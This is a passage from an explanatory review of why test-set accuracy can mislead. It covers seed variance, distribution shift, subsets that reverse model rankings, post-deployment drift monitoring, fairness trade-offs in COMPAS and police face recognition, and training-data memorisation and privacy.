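Some of the variation between seeds is noise from a limited test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. But when Jordan split the test set into halves, the top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The runs' true accuracies had an estimated standard deviation of 0.03 points.

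Jordan found almost the same figure for a thousand networks on ImageNet, but the figure rose to 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. We should expect this if pipelines are underspecified. Training determines accuracy on familiar data quite tightly but constrains behaviour on other data much less. One exception was the larger version of BERT, whose fine-tuning was so unstable that true accuracy varied by about two points even on familiar data.

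Seed variation also makes it harder to show that one method beats another. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) add it to the usual standard error (SE) of the difference between two medical imaging models. The squared standard error becomes SE² + δ₁² + δ₂², where δ₁ and δ₂ are the standard deviations between seeds for the two methods. If both are one percentage point, the standard error is at least 1.4 points however large the test set is. A method that leads by one point would then have about a 24% chance of being the worse one. The paper concludes that a lead should exceed three points before anyone relies on it.

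That seems too strict for large test sets. Their figure of one point comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, where models trained with different seeds would appear to differ even if they were equally good. For a yes-or-no classifier, Jordan derives a variance from this source of about e/(2n), where e is the error rate and n the number of test cases. With a 10% error rate and 157 cases, the scores of equally good models would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Sanchez and colleagues expect the overall variation to shrink on larger test sets, though perhaps not within subgroups of patients.

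A standard deviation can also miss the occasional very bad run. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments, each run with 100 random seeds, on image classifiers and on models that forecast quantities such as traffic and weather. A run counted as unusually bad if it was worse than the middle half of the results by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. If results followed a bell curve, about 0.35 runs per hundred would be this bad. The rate was 1.0 for image classifiers and 2.8 for forecasting models. Larger models were not consistently steadier, and image classifiers with a good average did not necessarily have a narrow spread.

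Testing on the ordinary test set reveals these bad runs, so a developer who tests the finished model can discard them. They are dangerous mainly when someone retrains a model and assumes the published score still applies. The failures D'Amour and colleagues describe are harder to deal with because the ordinary test does not reveal them.

### Language models

Language models are trained in at least two stages, and the random seed used in the first can still affect a model after later training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. The models differed only in their seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles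 between lines connecting cities. Each example used cities only from the Americas or only from elsewhere.

The 278 models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% on questions that mixed the two groups. Only 15 models scored 30% or more, and choosing the models with the lowest loss found these about as often as choosing at random. Accuracy on the familiar kind of question predicted success no better, since the typical model reached 89% on it and many that did so failed on the mixed questions.

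This was an artificial task, and results from ordinary text are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of language models with up to 410 million parameters and found that training was highly consistent, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models with different seeds became more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. Agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones. Scale may therefore reduce differences between runs more on everyday text than on unusual inputs, which are also the least represented in test sets. But the models studied are tiny by current standards, and pretraining a large model many times to check would be very expensive.

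### Does averaging remove the problem?

Developers can reduce the effect of a lucky or unlucky seed by training many models and averaging their predictions, which is known as an ensemble. In the studies that Sanchez and colleagues collected, averaging cut the standard deviation between seeds from 0.024 to 0.005 on a task of detecting cancer in lymph nodes, and from 0.022 to 0.012 on a task of detecting pancreatic cancer, on a scale from 0 to 1. D'Amour and colleagues also found that averaging improved accuracy on both ImageNet and the stress tests.

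However, averaging models helps only when most of them are right. If 60% of seeds produce a model that follows the wrong cue, a majority vote of 51 models will follow it about 93% of the time. If the share were 40%, the vote would follow it only about 7% of the time. On pixelated pictures, the average of all 50 copies of ResNet-50 never beat the best single copy. If every model relies on surgical ink, their average will too.

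Ensembles may be more useful as a warning. In experiments with coloured digits in *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), accuracy was 95% when half the training digits were coloured and 41% when colour matched the label every time. In the second case, the models contradicted one another with full confidence on almost all test images. A user who saw this disagreement would know not to rely on the answers. Agreement is less informative, because the models may all have learned the same shortcut.

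### Adding the missing requirement

The alternative is to state what the model must do besides score well, and then select or train models accordingly. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Staff take most routine blood samples in the morning, so a sample taken at another hour suggests that someone was already worried about the patient. When the researchers shifted the recorded times, two copies of the network trained with different random seeds changed their decisions, mostly for different patients. The extra requirement here would be that the model not rely on the time of day. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without that information did just as well on the ordinary test set.

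Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, obtained a similar result with records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. A neural network and a model built from decision trees both predicted that, with everything else equal, survival would sometimes improve at a more advanced stage of cancer, but they disagreed about where. The researchers asked clinicians which factors should only ever raise or only ever lower the chance of survival, and built these rules into the decision-tree model without reducing its predictive performance. This method only enforces requirements that somebody thinks to write down.

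Choosing the seed that does best on a stress test is simpler, but its advantage may not carry over to new data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares models by the share of test inputs for which small changes provably don't affect the model's prediction. For handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 0.97, but the correlation was weak for a dataset called Mars Frost.

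Researchers can also choose stress tests to tell the remaining candidates apart. Khanzadeh and colleagues start with a list of explanations that fit the data equally well. Their program finds the smallest change to an input for which two of them predict different responses, such as recolouring one digit, and observes how the real system responds. It then discards every explanation that predicted a different response. The program repeats this until no change within a fixed size limit would separate the remaining explanations. If each test has a yes-or-no answer, separating C different patterns of behaviour takes at least log₂ C tests in the worst case, so a thousand patterns need at least ten. For the digit networks, the procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

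The remaining explanations correctly predict how the network will respond to every change within the limit, including changes nobody tried, but only if the original list included the true explanation. Some of the networks bypassed an internal step that every listed explanation relied on, so the guarantee could fail undetected. Twenty additional random edits exposed 69% of the affected guarantees. Without such a list, researchers have to look inside a network to find which cue it uses.

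## What happens when the world differs from the test data?

A network that uses an unreliable cue may score well until the data change. Distribution shift can also raise the error rate of a network that uses sensible cues, because the new setting may have harder cases, more patients with the disease, or a different definition of the disease.

### Three kinds of shift

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. On 22,281 test images, it found 47% of the enlarged hearts (its sensitivity) and cleared 94% of the other images (its specificity), for an accuracy of 87%. These figures imply that about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart. In 1,000 such images, the network would miss about 80 of 150 enlarged hearts and wrongly flag about 51 of the other 850 images.

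Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. The network erred on 9% of images from patients under 60 and 16% of those from older patients. If nine in ten patients at a second hospital are over 60, and the error rate for each age group is the same there, the network's overall error rate will be 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 9%, or about 15%.

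Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the images within each group, sick or healthy, look the same as before. Sensitivity and specificity stay constant, but the error rate changes. If 30% of patients at a heart clinic have enlarged hearts, then of every 1,000 patients the network will miss 159 who have the condition and wrongly flag 42 who don't, an error rate of 20%. In a screening programme where only 2% have the condition, the error rate falls to 7%, but only 14% of the patients the network flags will have an enlarged heart, compared with 58% in the original test.

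Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. Suppose another hospital has identical patients but uses a broader definition of an enlarged heart, so 50 of the 850 hearts previously called normal now count as enlarged. If the network flags 6% of these, as it does other normal hearts, three of its false alarms become correct and 47 of its correct answers become misses. The error rate rises from 13% to 17.5%, although neither the images nor the network's outputs have changed.

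Real shifts often mix all three, and hospital records may not contain the differences that matter. When Bissoto and colleagues grouped patients by recorded attributes such as age, sex and other diagnoses, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. When a program grouped the images by how networks represented them, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the program also used the network's predictions to form its groups. In the worst group, the network flagged nearly everyone, which guarantees many false alarms. But some differences are hard to explain this way. In two groups of X-rays showing tubes or other devices, the network found 39% of enlarged hearts in one group and 15% in the other, and no recorded attribute explained the gap.

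### Accuracy on the line

A hospital choosing between several models wants to know whether the one that performs best elsewhere will also perform best locally. Early evidence was encouraging. Models kept almost the same order on the rebuilt ImageNet, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) found the same on a rebuilt CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one, compared with about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.

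Part of the ImageNet drop came from a statistical bias in how the new pictures were selected. Recht and colleagues tried to match the quality of the old pictures using the share of annotators who agreed with each label. With few annotators per picture, some pictures get a high share by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured these shares again and corrected for the bias, which left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. The stable ranking of models did not depend on this correction.

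In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested the pattern on more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution against its accuracy on data from a different distribution. They stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is harder to achieve. The models fell close to a straight line, which explained 99.6% of the variation on the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing the network design, the amount of data or the length of training moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

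Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Many took it as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a shortcut that helps on familiar data but hurts on new data should make the models with higher test scores perform worse on the new data. But models are usually less accurate on new data than on familiar data, so a hospital can use the pattern to choose a model but still has to measure how often that model errs.

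Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Among models that detected tumours in tissue slides with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread.

### Subsets where better models do worse

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an overall trend, in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data, could hide parts of the new data where those models do worse. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B on familiar data. At a new hospital, A is 72% accurate on three quarters of the images and B is 75% accurate. On the rest, A is 95% accurate and B is 70% accurate. A is more accurate overall, at about 78% to B's 74%, but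 less accurate on three quarters of the images.

Their method, OODSelect, starts with a table recording which models classified which new examples correctly. It gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and calculates each model's accuracy on the weighted examples. It then adjusts the weights to minimize the correlation between this accuracy and accuracy on familiar data. A penalty keeps the total weight close to the chosen subset size. The researchers used 60% of the models to select the examples and 20% to choose between versions of the selection, then reported correlations for the remaining 20%.

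They tried this on seven sets of new data, with 710 to 4,200 models for each. The table shows the largest subset for which they reported a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the correlation between the models' ranks, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models.

| New data | Examples | Correlation on all | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
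|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
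| Sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

On larger subsets, the relation disappeared but did not reverse. The correlation was below 0.3 on 84% of the X-rays, 61% of the wildlife photographs and about half of the sketches.

Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions don't change when they use ranks. This is true for most of the table, but not for the sketches or the largest subset from hospital 5, where the rank correlation is positive. A few extreme models probably produced the reversal in those two cases. For hospital 5, ranks do reverse on a smaller subset of 15,000 slides.

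The X-ray models had to tell whether an image showed any abnormality. They were trained on four pooled collections and tested on a fifth, from a single institution. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest cavity. Patients with the pleural conditions were somewhat overrepresented in the selected subset.

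This result became widely known in a stronger form. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an MIT News article, reports a warning from the senior researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi that the model with the best average might do worse than all the others on 6% to 75% of cases in a new setting. Jarvis adds that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. For the largest X-ray subset, the correlation of −0.46 is too weak to support this. Models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on that subset, but accuracy on familiar data explained only about a fifth of the variation. The stronger description fits a subset of 30,000 images, or 42%, where the correlation was −0.99 and the ranking almost exactly reversed. A correlation also does not show how much worse the better models did, and in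 the example of models A and B the difference was only three points.

### Does choosing the subset afterwards weaken the conclusion?

A search through 71,433 images will turn up some patterns by luck, but these reversals also appeared in models that took no part in the selection, where lucky patterns should have vanished. Those models might still share quirks with the ones used for selection, so Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the X-ray experiment with entirely different network designs in the two groups. The reversal weakened but remained. Random subsets of a reasonable size kept the usual positive correlation.

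The reversals are real for these images and this kind of model, but their cause is less certain. Label errors could produce the same pattern. In a yes-or-no task, a model that correctly classifies a mislabelled image is marked wrong, so better models will score lower on such images. A search for images that good models get wrong may therefore pick out mislabelled ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined 1,892 ImageNet pictures that 66 classifiers all got wrong. When people relabelled them, 61% turned out to have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the pictures. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

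Salaudeen and colleagues argue that their subsets are not simply hard or mislabelled, because the correlation on the most frequently misclassified examples was close to zero. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an image that every model misclassifies cannot be used to distinguish good models from bad ones, whatever the reason for the failure. And on the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays, the correlation was −0.44, which label errors could cause. Label errors seem unlikely to account for most of a 55,000-image subset, but only relabelling a random sample of it would show how many there are.

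Errors in the training labels can also reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) added wrong labels to coloured digits and satellite images, then trained models on them. With many wrong labels, models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on new data. On satellite images, this happened only if training continued until the models had memorised the wrong labels.

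These doubts are more about what causes the reversals than about the advice to look beyond average performance. The tumour detectors that Miller and colleagues studied performed unpredictably at a new hospital even though nobody had selected the examples. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a similar failure when the link between a label and the source of the data changes. Such a link can form, for instance, when most sick patients in the training data come from one hospital. A model's accuracy on its worst group in familiar data did not reliably predict its accuracy on the worst group in new data.

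Researchers don't yet know how common such reversals are. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of averaging over different kinds of examples, but they wrote "can be" in the abstract in the conference proceedings, which fits the evidence better. A hospital can't run the search until it has its own labelled images, but it can test the chosen model on each important group of patients and compare its results for each group with those of the models it rejected.

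### Estimating accuracy without labels

A new hospital may have thousands of X-rays and no confirmed diagnoses for them. If only the prevalence of the condition has changed, the hospital can still estimate the network's error rate from its outputs alone. The network in the first example flags 47% of enlarged hearts and 6% of other hearts, so it should flag about 12% of patients when 15% have the condition and 18% when 30% do. If it flags 18%, the hospital can infer a prevalence of 30% and an error rate of 20%.

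One method predicts accuracy on new data from the network's confidence. It sets a confidence threshold on labelled familiar data so that the share of cases above the threshold equals the known accuracy, say 87%. If only 80% of the new cases exceed that threshold, it predicts 80% accuracy. Another method measures how often different models give the same answer, which requires no labels. When models' accuracy on new data rises linearly with their accuracy on familiar data, their agreement often follows the same line.

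In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 sets of new data using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how closely a method's ranking of the models matched the order of their true accuracies. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and they counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7. The table shows six of the datasets.

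| New data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially damaged photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects on new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of women who were ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

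Earlier studies had mostly used artificially damaged pictures, on which these methods work best. The methods did worst on groups for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, most blond people in one set of training photographs were women, and models confidently classified blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence will then wrongly predict high accuracy. When Yu and colleagues split a dataset by type of object, with no strong shortcut involved, the five methods they tried averaged between 0.64 and 0.79.

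A method could rank models perfectly and still overestimate the accuracy of every one by ten percentage points. Moreover, a method that uses only the images and the network's outputs cannot detect concept shift. At the hospital with the broader definition of an enlarged heart, both are the same as before, so the method will still predict 87% accuracy when the true figure is 82.5%.

### Tracking a model after deployment

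Data can also change gradually after a model goes into use. If staff have confirmed answers for a sample of recent cases, they can compare the current error rate with the original one every day. But if each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a false alarm soon becomes almost certain. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence sequences, which are confidence intervals designed to hold at all times at once. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds the upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often staff check.

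Because the monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment, it can take a long time to detect a sudden failure. Suppose a network has had an error rate of 13% for 300 days, the tolerance is five percentage points, and the rate jumps to 30%. With equal numbers of patients each day, the average will not pass 18% for another 125 days, even if we ignore the extra margin for uncertainty. Restarting the average regularly shortens the delay, but each new period adds another chance of a false alarm.

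Schirmer and colleagues also offer a version of their monitor that needs no new labels. It takes the share of predictions that are uncertain and subtracts the share that were uncertain but correct in the original test. If that share was 6% and the network is now uncertain about 30% of cases, the error rate is at least 24%. This holds only if the share of uncertain but correct predictions has not grown by more than the share of confident mistakes. They designed the monitor for models that keep adjusting to unlabelled data during use. These models can collapse to nearly zero accuracy without visible signs.

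After an alarm, staff still have to work out what to repair. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares a model's inputs. Its example is a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded activity may fall because customers are losing interest, in which case more of them will cancel. It may also fall because the software failed to match customers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, but staff may need to retrain the model in the first and fix the software in the second.

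Existing methods of estimating performance assume either that the population has changed or that the data are faulty. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases of the kinds that have become more common, which suits a population change. Optimal transport matches new cases with similar old ones and reuses the old labels, which suits a data fault that leaves the true answers unchanged. Leest and colleagues simulated both problems and measured how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score, a measure of detection quality between 0 and 1.

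| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When the assumption was wrong, or both problems occurred at once, the estimates were worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues instead record which steps of the pipeline failed and reproduce those failures in old labelled data. They also adjust the data for the change in population, then test the model on the result. Repeating the test without one of the faults shows how much repairing it would help. Separating the two causes generally improved the estimates on real datasets, though the faults were simulated and the method covers only faults that appear in the pipeline's records.

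### What large pretrained models change

The broad internet collections used to train large models already cover many of the cameras, styles and settings that would be new to a smaller model. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which process pictures and text, without training them on the specific tasks. On the subsets that reversed the ranking of ordinary networks, these models' accuracy on the two kinds of data was still positively correlated, with correlations ranging from 0.62 for one set of photographs to 0.94 for X-rays and 1.00 for tissue slides.

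Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. Such a model may have seen both kinds of data in training, or neither. The subsets were also chosen to expose the weaknesses of other models, and a search using vision-language models might find different subsets. *OODBench* (2026) reports that nine such models still did worse on unfamiliar examples. These drops in performance varied less between models than the drops on examples that were merely hard, so switching models may not help much. All nine models predate the current generation, and better training may have reduced the drops since.

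Label shift still affects broadly trained models. A model with the same sensitivity and specificity in every hospital will have a different error rate where the disease is more or less common. Concept shift is easier to correct in a language model, because staff can write their hospital's definition of an enlarged heart into the model's instructions. An ordinary classifier usually needs retraining or a new decision threshold. Someone still has to notice that the definitions differ and use local cases to check that the model follows the hospital's definition.

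## What harms can a model with an acceptable error rate still cause?

Goldman and Tsotsos describe a network with an error rate of 1%, give or take half a percentage point, in a setting where 5% is acceptable. Group A makes up 99% of the population and group B the other 1%. The network could be right about everyone in group A and wrong about everyone in group B and still be well within the 5% limit.

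A tester who records only right and wrong answers can't distinguish this network from one that errs on 1% of each group. Recording each person's group would expose such an extreme failure, but might not expose a milder one. A random test of 1,000 people includes about ten from group B. If the network erred on 20% of that group, it would still have an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

### Unequal errors

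Comparisons between groups usually separate false positives from false negatives. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without a condition whom the model flags, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the condition whom it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines four criteria of equal treatment.

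| Criterion | What must be the same in each group |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of people the model flags |
| Error rate balance | The false-positive rate and the false-negative rate |
| Predictive parity | The positive predictive value |
| Calibration | The share of people with the condition among those who get the same risk score |

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls error rate balance "equalized odds". Under this criterion, people who have the condition are equally likely to be flagged whatever their group, and the same holds among people who don't have it.

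These criteria conflicted in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were true. Chouldechova explains this with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no classifier, where p is the share of a group that has the condition:

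FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, they can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates, unless the model produces no false positives. Base rates differ in the COMPAS data, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for calibration, which holds however the scores are computed, including by neural networks.

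An example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how making error rates similar across two groups can create other disparities. Half of the first group and 30% of the second have a condition, and the model flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. Among those flagged, 73% of the first group and 69% of the second have the condition, but the false positive rates are 27% and 9%. Lowering the cut-off for the second group to 30% brings all the error rates to between 26% and 29%. However, only about 54% of the people flagged in the second group would then have the condition, and two people in different groups with the same score could get different decisions.

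Equal error rates can also mislead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false positive rate falls if more people who will not reoffend enter the group being scored. The same people are still wrongly detained, but their number is divided by a larger total. Making predictions for one group less accurate can sometimes lower this rate too.

### A police face search

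British police use facial recognition software to compare pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns photographs whose similarity to the picture exceeds a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software with 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs. The table shows how often the software found people who were in the database and how often it returned a false match for people who were not.

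| Threshold | People found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |

The overall figures look good at a threshold of 0.80, but one in ten searches for a black woman who was not in the database returned someone else. The rate for white women was 0.1%, about a hundredth as high. That ratio is very uncertain because 0.1% is roughly one false match among the pictures of the 82 white women. However, chance would produce a difference this large between white volunteers and the others less than once in a thousand tests.

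Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but made the misses unequal across racial groups. The software then failed to find 13% of black volunteers, 9% of white volunteers and 2% of Asian volunteers. The two kinds of error also harm different people. A miss may leave a crime unsolved, while a false match can make a suspect of someone whose photograph is in the database.

Error rates in actual use may differ from those in the test, because the volunteers' pictures were mostly clear and the real database is about 100 times larger than the test database. The laboratory also calculated that if searches followed the pattern of police arrests, the demographics of the people in the search pictures could affect who appears in the results more than the software's bias does.

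The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) emphasises that trained staff check every match and says the department has bought a replacement that can run without significant differences between groups. In November 2026, police inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

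### Errors of unequal seriousness

Suppose two models each make 100 errors in 10,000 cases, so both are 99% accurate. Model A misses one illness and raises 99 false alarms, while model B misses 50 illnesses and raises 50 false alarms. If a missed illness causes 1,000 units of harm and a false alarm causes 1, the total harm is 1,099 units for model A and 50,050 for model B.

Model A is better whenever a miss does more harm than a false alarm, so this choice doesn't require knowing exactly how much harm each does. But suppose a third model misses nothing and raises 400 false alarms, making four times as many errors as model A. It is better than model A only if a miss is more than 301 times as harmful as a false alarm, so choosing between these two requires a fairly specific judgement.

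The relative harm of misses and false alarms also determines where to set a model's cut-off. If a patient has a probability p of being ill, not flagging them has an expected harm of p × M, where M is the harm of a miss. Flagging them has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, where F is the harm of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore less harmful on average when p is above F/(F + M). If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, doctors should investigate anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of illness. For predicting reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Those figures give cut-offs of 28% and about 6%, so the same defendant could be high-risk under one estimate and low-risk under the other.

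Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, show that a model with higher overall accuracy can miss more cases of a dangerous condition. They asked small medical models whether chest X-rays showed each of seven conditions. MedGemma was right 70% of the time and Lingshu 62%. On a second set of images, in which radiologists had outlined every collapsed lung, MedGemma missed 53% of these cases and Lingshu missed 14%. Lingshu raised false alarms on 25% of the other images, compared with 5% for MedGemma, but an untreated collapsed lung can kill within hours. Neither model is accurate enough for a clinic to rely on, but the same reversal could occur between better models because overall accuracy gives every condition the same weight.

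### Revealing the training data

A model can also harm people without making any errors, in ways that test-set accuracy doesn't measure. For example, if a hospital trains a language model on patients' letters, the model might reveal a patient's real diagnosis when given their name.

A model has memorised a passage if it gives that passage an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training data. Good models can also guess predictable text they have never seen. To distinguish memorisation from prediction, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 newer ones. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly for 0.74% of the training passages and for only one of the newer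 passages, which turned out to repeat older text. With continuations of ten tokens, the rate was 7.5% for training passages, but predictability could explain about a quarter of those matches.

Cooper and colleagues also studied whole books. They counted a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorised if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any original passage in a later book by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. It was likely to reproduce only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 attempts, so failing to extract a passage is weak evidence that the model has not memorised it.

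Private records may be safer than these figures suggest. Many copies of a famous novel's text circulate online, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely. But even a rate of 0.7% would expose 7,000 passages in a million.

An attacker uses membership inference to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker already has the record. For example, if the training data came only from patients at an HIV clinic, membership would reveal a diagnosis. Most attacks check whether the model predicts a text better than expected. One of the simplest compares the model's loss on the text with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the text.

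*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks for identifying which texts the OLMo 2 models were trained on. It matched training texts with unseen texts of similar wording and, where possible, similar date and quality, so that an attack couldn't succeed just by separating older texts from newer ones. It scored each attack by the probability that it ranked a random training text above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best attacks averaged 0.68.

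This average also hides large differences between types of data. The five strongest attacks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on a set of school mathematics problems used to train the newer OLMo 3 models, but scored much closer to chance on ordinary web text. An organisation that relied on the average would underestimate the risk to data resembling the mathematics problems.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record from the trained model, including by attacks nobody has invented yet. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models:

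Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the result would have been almost as likely without the record, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise, which tends to reduce accuracy. If δ is zero and an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was used, access to the trained model can raise that estimate to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, and 73% when ε is 1. When ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee alone provides almost no protection.

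### Choosing what to measure

Many of these harms are statistical quantities that a more thorough test could measure. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) presents a method that can check every combination of race, sex and age group for unusually high error rates. In the COMPAS data, it traced the high false positive rate among black defendants to younger defendants in that group. Kale and Bajwa found what the average had hidden just by reporting each condition separately.

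Evaluators have to choose groups before they can compare them. The National Physical Laboratory studied three ethnic groups because they were the largest in the population and in arrest records, and it gave no separate results for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. Dividing the rest by sex, ethnicity and four age bands would have left about 16 people in each group, too few to measure rare errors. Developers who use differential privacy must similarly choose whether the guarantee applies to each scan or each patient. If ε is 0.1 for each scan and a patient has 50 scans in the training data, the guarantee for that patient weakens to ε = 5.

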